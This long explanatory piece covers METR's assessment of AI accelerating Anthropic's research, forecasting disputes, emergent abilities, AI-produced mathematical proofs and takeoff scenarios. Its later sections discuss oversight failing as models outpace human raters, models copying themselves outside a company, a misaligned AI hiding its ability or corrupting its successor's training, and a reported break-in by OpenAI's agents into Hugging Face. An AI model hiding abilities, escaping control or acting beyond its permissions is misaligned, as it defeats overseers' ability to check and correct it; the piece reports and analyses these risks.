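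METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at 1.2 times that pace without AI. If it is moving at only 1.3 times its old pace, AI adds about a quarter of the old pace, which is useful but much less alarming. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

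AI mostly assists employees, who told METR that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some described "signs of life". METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

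METR also says its overall estimate may be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or because AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The estimate may be too low if AECI understates growth in real-world effects, as it sometimes has, or if METR gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, so scores have less room to rise.

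Readers can't weigh these possibilities properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy if the acceleration is real and dangerous. But the public must still rely on METR's judgement, and METR's own team still disagreed after seeing the evidence. METR says much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

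The assessors' independence therefore matters more than usual. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

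### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, according to The Indian Express. It is double the gain that staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR calls such reports hard to interpret. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, it had already concluded that a similar source, a staff survey, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge their productivity gains.

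Even if the employees are right, a twelvefold gain in their productivity would not make Anthropic's models improve twelve times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace to the productivity gain it would require. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.)

AI progress comes partly from training compute and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to contribute three times as much as before, because their share must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old overall pace. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 times from her own assumptions, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

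Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally and labour has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the productivity gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates that the gain would need to be about tenfold after several months.

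Her answer is close to what the employees reported, but this is weak confirmation because the calculation is sensitive to how much labour matters compared with experiments. If labour has a weight of one third, roughly its share of costs in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the required gain is the cube instead of the square, or 8 to 27 times. Together, both weights give a range of 4 to 27 times, which would be consistent with almost any large figure the staff might have given.

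The amount of code that Anthropic produces is a more objective measure. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this implies more than a doubling of a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. In the same kind of model that Cotra uses, if coding counts for half of a researcher's work and the rest does not change, eight times as much code makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive. But Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as good and as concise as lines people used to write, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even a 2.8-fold gain is below Cotra's range, so AI would have to help with much more than writing code to account for a doubled pace.

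### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether progress speeds up by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two has formal consequences for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safety measures to the dangers of its models, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

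In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

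In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

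No measurement described here is precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. If a rule takes effect at exactly 2, whoever chooses the baseline and the method, for now Anthropic, therefore decides whether it applies.

### Why other measurements look steadier

The public record shows much less acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 in August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in late 2025, and companies had released their models as promptly as before, the rate should have been closer to 30 points a year.

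The index had already sped up once. Epoch AI tried several kinds of curve on the data, including one straight line, two straight lines and an exponential, and found that the top score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. It connects the change to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress apparently sped up because people found a better way to train and use models, and the score then followed another fairly straight line. This shows that the pace can nearly double without continuing to climb. METR's baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, falls almost entirely within the faster period, which makes a further doubling more impressive.

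METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon," can't establish whether AI progress is accelerating. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tests are now too easy to measure the newest models accurately, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable.

Results are even less impressive when models do research without help. At OpenAI, a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour internal research tasks that models completed successfully. Naam interprets those records as showing no change over time.

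In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) described a harder test. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but the judges had worked on the same questions and were well placed to assess the quality of the research.

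These findings are compatible with METR's because most of them concern whether an AI can finish a project alone, and an AI that can't may still save a researcher a great deal of time. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours. With an AI that writes the code in minutes, the person still spends two hours deciding what to try and correcting mistakes. The AI fails a test of unaided work, but the researcher finishes about four times as fast. The rejected papers show that people still have to supply judgement, as Anthropic's employees also told METR.

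AI performance also depends on the kind of task. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a test can score the answer. The agents in the July experiment managed the engineering, the part most like those tasks, but failed on the open-ended part.

Delays in releasing models could explain much of the gap with the public index. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 28 points a year, twice the old rate of 14, but its release delay grows by six months over that year. The public then sees only six months of the internal progress, or 14 points, and the trend looks unchanged. Something like this may be happening, since Anthropic had still not released Model 2 in early November, several months after training ended. If delay is the explanation, the public index should rise well above its trend when companies release the models they have held back. If it doesn't, Anthropic may have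 been catching up from a slow start while the industry kept improving at about its old rate.

### How forecasts moved, and how earlier ones did

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, changed his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, meaning he thought one was as likely as not to exist by then.

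The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published very different forecasts in June. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median "superforecaster" in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Part of the gap comes from these definitions, because an AI could surpass every AI researcher and still be a poor judge or diplomat. The panel also answered in April and May, months before METR's report. But definitions alone don't easily explain a gap of more than twenty years. Someone who accepted both dates would have to believe that superhuman AI researchers could work on the remaining occupations for two decades before mastering them all. Reed's argument about missing data gives one reason for a delay, but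 he expects it to last years, not decades. Most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about how soon AI will automate AI research, and how much would follow if it did.

Most of the recent forecasts that can be checked against METR's result were too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on how fast models were learning to handle longer tasks, forecast that AI might double the pace of companies' internal research around early 2028 if the trend at the time continued. METR's central estimate puts that doubling more than a year earlier. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, was several months too slow by Mowshowitz's reckoning. The Forecasting Research Institute has said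 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

This record is a reason to distrust the later dates, but it has two weaknesses. First, several of these forecasts are judged against METR's estimate, which is uncertain enough that METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. Second, most of the other evidence concerns benchmarks, where AI has repeatedly beaten expectations. Forecasts about AGI or superintelligence remain untested, except those whose dates have passed, such as Good's guess that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Forecasters can underestimate how quickly test scores will rise and still overestimate how quickly later developments will follow.

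Extrapolating from recent data gives even earlier dates. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, with people still supervising. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends that trend and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the trend covers only six months and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The remaining work is also likely to be harder to automate than the first 26 percent, since companies tend to start with what AI does well.

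### From a doubled rate to a sudden takeoff

Progress becomes explosive only if the speed-up keeps growing. If the rate of progress doubles and then stays constant, what would have taken ten years takes five, which is still a gradual takeoff.

The table shows how much depends on this. In it, progress starts at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again at fixed intervals. Nobody knows how much progress at the old rate separates today's systems from superintelligence, so the two distances are only examples.

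| The pace doubles again | Time to make 5 years of old progress | Time to make 10 years of old progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| never | 30 months | 60 months |
| every 18 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| every 12 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| every 6 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| every 3 months | 10 months | 13 months |

Epoch AI dates one speed-up to April 2024, and METR finds another after October 2025, about eighteen months later. If speed-ups continued at that interval, the change would spread over two or three years. The two come from different indexes and probably had different causes, so they hardly amount to a trend. But they do show that the record so far is far from a doubling every three months, which is roughly the pace needed to fit the same change into about a year.

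Cotra argues that the interval could shrink quickly because better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR also sees a significant risk of further acceleration because it found no strong diminishing returns. Reported productivity doubled within a few months, which seems to be further evidence of acceleration.

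By Cotra's own reasoning, however, productivity could double from sixfold to twelvefold without progress speeding up. If ideas get harder to find, researchers need ever larger gains from AI just to keep progress at twice its old rate. Whether the pace is accelerating or holding steady depends on the returns parameter r and on how soon each gain reaches the next model. Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that would bear most directly on r, but outsiders can watch whether the slope after October 2025 gets steeper over the next several models. If the pace were doubling every three months, Anthropic would make more than seven years of progress at its old rate in the twelve months after METR's assessment, compared with two years if the pace stayed where METR found it.

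## Why steady progress can bring sudden change, and fast progress slow change

The pace of research inside an AI company does not determine the pace of change outside it. A model whose score on a capability index rises by the same amount every year can go from failing at a job to doing it reliably within months, because for many jobs partial ability is of little use. Scores can also rise very quickly while hospitals and factories carry on as before, because people take years to test, approve and build around a new technology.

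### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten steps and one wrong step ruins it. An AI that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p^10. It succeeds 11 percent of the time at p = 0.8, 35 percent at 0.9, and 90 percent at 0.99. The more steps a task has, the more sharply the success rate rises as p approaches 1. In the table, the AI's error rate per step halves every year, which is steady progress.

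| Year | Each step right | Ten-step task completed | Hundred-step task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 11% | about 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 35% | about 0 |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 1% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 94% | 53% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |

Someone who tests the AI only on the hundred-step task sees almost no success for two years, then a rise from 1 percent to 53 percent over the next three. Over the same period, the gains on single steps shrink every year, from ten percentage points to less than one. A forecaster could have calculated the hundred-step curve in advance from the single-step figures, but could not have extrapolated it from only the first two results on the hundred-step task.

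Real work is often more forgiving, because an AI can notice and fix its mistakes. But that ability can also arrive suddenly. Suppose the AI still gets 80 percent of steps right, and its developers add a checker that catches nine out of ten wrong steps and makes the AI redo each one until the checker finds no error. About 97.6 percent of steps now end up right, and the AI completes the ten-step task 78 percent of the time instead of 11, although it is no more likely to get a step right on its first try.

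### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent abilities", which are missing in small language models but appear suddenly once a model is large enough. On some tasks, including multi-step reasoning, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. If that was right, researchers could not use tests on today's model to predict what the next one would be able to do.

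Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer matches, so a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit sum right scores zero. When they plotted finer measures, such as the probability a model gave to each correct piece of the answer, most of the jumps became smooth curves. They acknowledged that some of the jumps might be real.

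Later work supports their point about scoring. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a formula for how much all-or-nothing scoring delays visible progress. If the error rate on one field of an answer falls in proportion to 1/(scale^α), a test that requires k correct fields at once shows success only at about k^(1/α) times the scale needed for one field. With α = 0.5 and ten fields, the model has to be a hundred times larger. In experiments with trained models, scores on multi-field answers jumped while scores on single fields rose gradually.

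Other experiments found jumps that better scoring does not remove. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested partly trained models on multiple-choice exams, using two continuous measures alongside plain accuracy. On all three, the models did no better than guessing until their training loss (their error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models formed separate clusters of better and worse performers, even under a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures. The addition models and the small language models are far from the leading systems, so these results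 show that real jumps can happen, but not how common they are in those systems.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure makes its growth look smooth. It probably shouldn't for someone trying to forecast the ability, since the finer measure gives warning. For someone who has to live with the consequences, the all-or-nothing score may be what matters. For example, an intruder who has to get past ten defences gains little from getting past nine. The 2023 argument shows that people could often have seen a jump coming if they had measured the right thing beforehand, but the jump is no less real for those it affects.

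### Mathematics crosses a threshold

AI's results in mathematics in 2025 and 2026 are the clearest recent case of a threshold. A mathematical proof is a long chain of steps, and one error can ruin it. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the top score on Epoch AI's broad index rose at about its usual rate.

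The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026. The correction accounts for little of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of 2025 would have solved only about 9 percent of the rest.

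Benchmark problems have known answers, but models soon began to produce proofs that nobody had found before. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. Much larger claims followed in the autumn, some of which have been independently checked much more thoroughly than others.

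| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes equations: a fluid can "blow up" when a smooth outside force acts on it | 8 September | OpenAI published a paper and a formal proof; the prize-giving institute calls the problem "apparently" settled |
| 722 manuscripts on open problems | 6 October | Mixed: some have formal proofs, and OpenAI withdrew three within a day |
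| Euler equations: blow-up with no outside force | 20 November | Readable paper and formal proof from its authors |
| Navier–Stokes equations: blow-up with no outside force | 20 November | Claimed; one part of the proof was still missing from the release |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Independent proof checkers accept it |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Claimed; the certification covers only the original hypothesis |

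The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and "blow-up" means that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents at once and had its proof after 88 hours. Putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, took another 17 hours. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) calls its process for judging such work "deliberately unhurried".

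The best-checked result is also the most famous. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude and released a proof in the form of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteer communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. They made four checks:

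1. The hypothesis, as Mathlib states it, is the real one. Experts in number theory had vetted that statement.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, and two of those checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

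The last check ran on an inert copy of the proof, so hidden malicious code could not have interfered. All of these tools would have had to miss an error for the proof to be wrong. That is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it does not explain why. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admits that he does not yet fully understand parts of the argument.

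According to the same article, the new claimed proof for Navier–Stokes depends on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and his co-author, Tristan Buckmaster, had yet to release. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranks the November results by how far people have "digested" them. He puts the Euler paper first because people can read it and the Riemann proof last because it exists only as code. This ranking is almost the reverse of the order in which outsiders have certified the results.

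OpenAI's October manuscripts need the most caution. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In one manuscript, OpenAI claimed a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The November certification implies that the statement is true, though OpenAI's own argument for it could still contain a mistake.

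Almost everybody expected this to take longer. Tao had speculated in October that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, and Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that another of the prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. Anyone who counted solved prize problems was like the forecaster who had only the hundred-step results. More detailed signs of progress had been available for about six months, in the May result, the benchmark scores and the October manuscripts.

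Mathematics may have crossed the threshold early because software can reliably check proofs. A model can try thousands of flawed arguments and lose only computing time, since the proof checker Lean rejects them. Understanding AI argues that the ability behind these proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, because tasks like planning a wedding have no such checker.

### What comes just before the breakthrough

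Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano have argued for years about what AI will look like shortly before it transforms the world. Yudkowsky expects it to look unimpressive. Hanson expects a long accumulation of inventions by many people, and Christiano expects people to already be using a slightly worse version of the transformative AI.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the step from apes to humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first quadrupling produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. By analogy, a company could enlarge its models many times with ordinary results and once with an extraordinary one. Yudkowsky also thinks that adding a missing piece can make everything else work. The Wright brothers built the first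 aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than giving a failed one four times the wingspan. The checker in the ten-step example is such a missing piece.

Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. Chimpanzees survive without technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it went unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzees to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to hire a sales department, and whose sales soar once it hires one. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they should find the simple improvements early and leave few large ones to be found later. Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not select people for building nuclear power stations either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes turned out to be general enough to build them, and generality might come just as abruptly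 to machines even if their makers are looking for it.

This example doesn't clearly support either man. Christiano explains why the human case might be special, but he assumes that developers can recognize which changes will matter before they try them. If a crucial change looks useless until two others are in place, even a company searching hard for improvements may find it late. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

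Hanson compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and then railways over many decades, with no single moment when industry arrived. His expectation that the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains has held up poorly, but his picture of how technology improves has held up better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, cites evidence that improvements in AI algorithms have come mostly from many small changes and less from breakthroughs. But Hanson assumed that innovators learn from one another, and the autumn's most striking proofs came from unreleased models at two companies.

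This secrecy is a problem for Christiano's view as well. As he would expect, a claimed proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis came before the full proof. But it came only about six weeks before, and the public could not use either model. A slightly worse model can prepare people for the next one only if they can use it for long enough to learn from it.

Yudkowsky regards the Riemann proof as a warning. He compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. The comparison fits his position because enrichment can rise smoothly for years, but a nuclear explosion requires crossing a threshold.

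### Testing the three against past technologies

Both sides can keep finding analogies, such as nuclear weapons and Bitcoin for Yudkowsky and chess programs and ships for Christiano. AI Impacts tried to do better by counting discontinuities in 38 trends from 21 case studies of technologies. It found jumps worth at least ten years of progress in 20 of the trends and at least a century in 15. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that only ten events produced jumps of at least a century that were also a clear break from what came before.

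AI Impacts (2019) found at least one large, clear jump in about a third of the trends it studied. That share is higher than it would be for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. The group describes its sample as heavily skewed towards them and suggests using the results as a loose upper bound. A separate tally in *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those would pass the stricter test, a possibility its author considers, the share falls to 8 percent.

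Even the higher figure covers long stretches of history. If, for illustration, each of the 38 trends ran for 200 years and 12 of them had one large jump, the chance of such a jump in a given trend in a given decade would be about 1.6 percent. This is only a starting point for a forecast of AI, because a decade in which machines begin to do their own research is hardly typical.

These results favour Christiano as a general rule, since most trends show no large, clear jump even in a sample chosen to contain them. But Yudkowsky's pattern does occur. Nuclear weapons, his main example, produced one of the clearest jumps in the study, in energy per unit of weight. One of Christiano's examples supports his view less well. AI Impacts (2015) counts eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships and six in their displacement, perhaps because a navy seldom builds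 a record-breaking ship, so each one appears as a jump. The study can hardly test Hanson's view, because it records how much a measure changed but not how many people contributed to the change.

This history is modest evidence against a single enormous leap in AI, but almost no evidence about how fast continuous progress could be. The researchers looked for departures from a trend, so they would not have counted fast growth that stayed on its trend. Also, none of the ships, bridges or bombs in the study helped to design their successors.

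### Delays outside the laboratory

Most useful things need more than computers and a checker, which are all a proof needs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. Genewein and colleagues describe this possibility as one in which even human-level AI has effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, at a pace that lets societies adapt without great disruption.

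Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to find the molecule and eight for trials and approval. If AI finds the molecule in a week, the drug still takes eight years. The trials are slow partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens in people's bodies, and a cleverer designer cannot shorten that wait much. Increasing production also takes time. If AI designs an excellent household robot today, and manufacturers make 10,000 in the first year and double production every year, they will take another ten years to reach about 10 million a year.

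Regulators also add delays. Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. In his view, the cars might work years before governments allow them on the road, while a dangerous system would not need government approval. The economic boom that Christiano's output test is meant to detect might therefore never happen. Yudkowsky also says an AI with bad intentions might hide its ability until it was strong enough to win, which would make progress look slower than it was.

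Delays can also bunch changes together. If AI finds a hundred good drugs in one year and regulators have enough staff to handle them all, patients notice nothing for eight years and then get a hundred new drugs at about the same time. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that each technology spreads in local bursts, so one trade or region may change quickly while others stay the same. Whether the whole economy changes suddenly depends on how many bursts overlap. Suppose each new technology raises output by 5 percent over the five years it takes to spread. If one arrives every five years, it adds about 1 percent a year to growth. If AI delivers ten at once and each spreads no faster than before, they add about 10 percent a year.

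So the slowness of any single technology is weaker evidence for a gradual takeoff than it seems. The better argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's side is that the ten technologies would need the same electricians, managers and inspectors. These workers couldn't serve all ten at once, so the bursts would spread out again.

### When ability and the economy move at different speeds

Genewein and colleagues start instead with the supply of computing power. They estimate that each year better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computation. These factors multiply to about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would mean a ten-billion-fold increase.

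It is uncertain how much this will increase AI's abilities. If each further step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, the tenfold yearly rise produces steady, linear gains, so fast progress in the inputs can bring slow change. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. If progress does continue, they expect it to look more like a series of transformations across science and technology than one great step when AI reaches human level. But their growth rates leave out legal constraints and robotics, so they describe what AI could do, not when people will allow it or have the machines for it.

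Today's AI abilities would spread even if the most advanced systems stopped improving, because they would become cheap to use. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion now will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Falling prices can turn gradual progress in the laboratory into sudden change in the economy. Suppose a firm pays a person $100 for a job that AI can already do, but only with $3,200 of computing. If that cost falls fourfold each year, it drops to $800, then $200, then $50. For two years no firm has a reason to switch, but in the third year every firm that pays about $100 does. If the work is already done on office computers, many of them could switch within months. Gradual gains in reliability have the same effect where an insurer or regulator sets a minimum.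 An AI driver that improves a little each year may become legal overnight. Price leads to a less sudden switch if the job needs the newest models, which may use much more computation than older ones.

AI ability can also jump suddenly while the economy changes little, if a laboratory makes rapid progress and keeps it in-house. Suppose a company goes from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in nine months. Its customers would still be rolling out the previous model, and economic statistics for the year would look ordinary. But the company's own researchers could use each new model the day it finished training, so AI could keep speeding up AI research without waiting for anyone outside the company to adopt it.

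Slow adoption can still slow that loop by limiting the money available for chips. Companies buy chips with revenue or with money from investors who expect revenue. If slow sales stopped hardware spending from growing, effective compute would grow only through better chips and algorithms, by about fourfold a year instead of tenfold. A tenfold gain would then take about 20 months instead of 12. The delay would matter in a ten-year takeoff but would barely affect a nine-month one, because the company would already own the chips.

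## How a sudden takeoff could end in catastrophe

Many dangers of advanced AI do not depend on how fast it arrives. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would be dangerous even after a thirty-year takeoff, and so would a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or consent. Speed adds to these dangers when AI's abilities grow faster than the safeguards. Ord names three that could fall behind: safety research, deliberation inside the AI company, and society's ability to understand and respond. If all three sped up as much as AI did, a takeoff ten times as fast would be no more dangerous.

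Suppose people take six months on average to find a serious fault in a new model, with the same chance of finding it on any day. If the company trains the next model a year later, the chance that nobody has found the fault by then is 14 percent. It rises to 61 percent if the next model comes after three months, and to 85 percent if it comes after one. But if AI also made the search ten times as fast, the chance in the one-month case would fall to 19 percent.

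In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that safety could fall far behind. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's AI methods, and senior people at AI companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner, but could also outpace society's ability to adapt, cause people to lose control of AI, and break down the checks that stop anyone from gaining too much power.

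They estimate the pace using the standard growth model and averages from three fields of AI research. These give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the returns parameter r is about 1.4. If AI did all the research, each doubling of software quality would then take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

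This scenario is for planning rather than forecasting, and it assumes full automation and no shortage of chips or data. In two of the three fields, the 90 percent interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues add that past data may make r look too high, because companies were also buying far more chips while their software improved.

### Safety tests on weaker systems

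A safety test result may not carry over to the next model if the current one passed only because it lacked a dangerous ability. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model can copy itself to a computer outside the company and finds that it can't. That model is safe in this respect whatever its aims are. A later model that can copy itself is safe only if its training has left it with no tendency to try, which the test never examined.

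Methods that rely on human judgement have a similar limit. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he calls the method "extremely difficult to scale" and expects it to break down at some point. Once a model's work is too advanced for the raters to follow, they can only reward answers that look right to them.

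Researchers who noticed that a test had stopped working could spend a year designing a better one in a gradual takeoff, but would have only weeks in a sudden one, when AI systems would be doing most of the research that the humans were trying to check. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. If a company ran 2 million and assigned 2,000 people to supervise them, each person would have less than half a minute of an eight-hour day to review a full day's work by each AI researcher.

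Other AI systems would therefore have to do nearly all the checking, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. They also warn that people who do less of the research could lose the skill to find faults in it, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successor. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI says it did not trace the attack to them until 20 July, a day before the public disclosure described in Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026).

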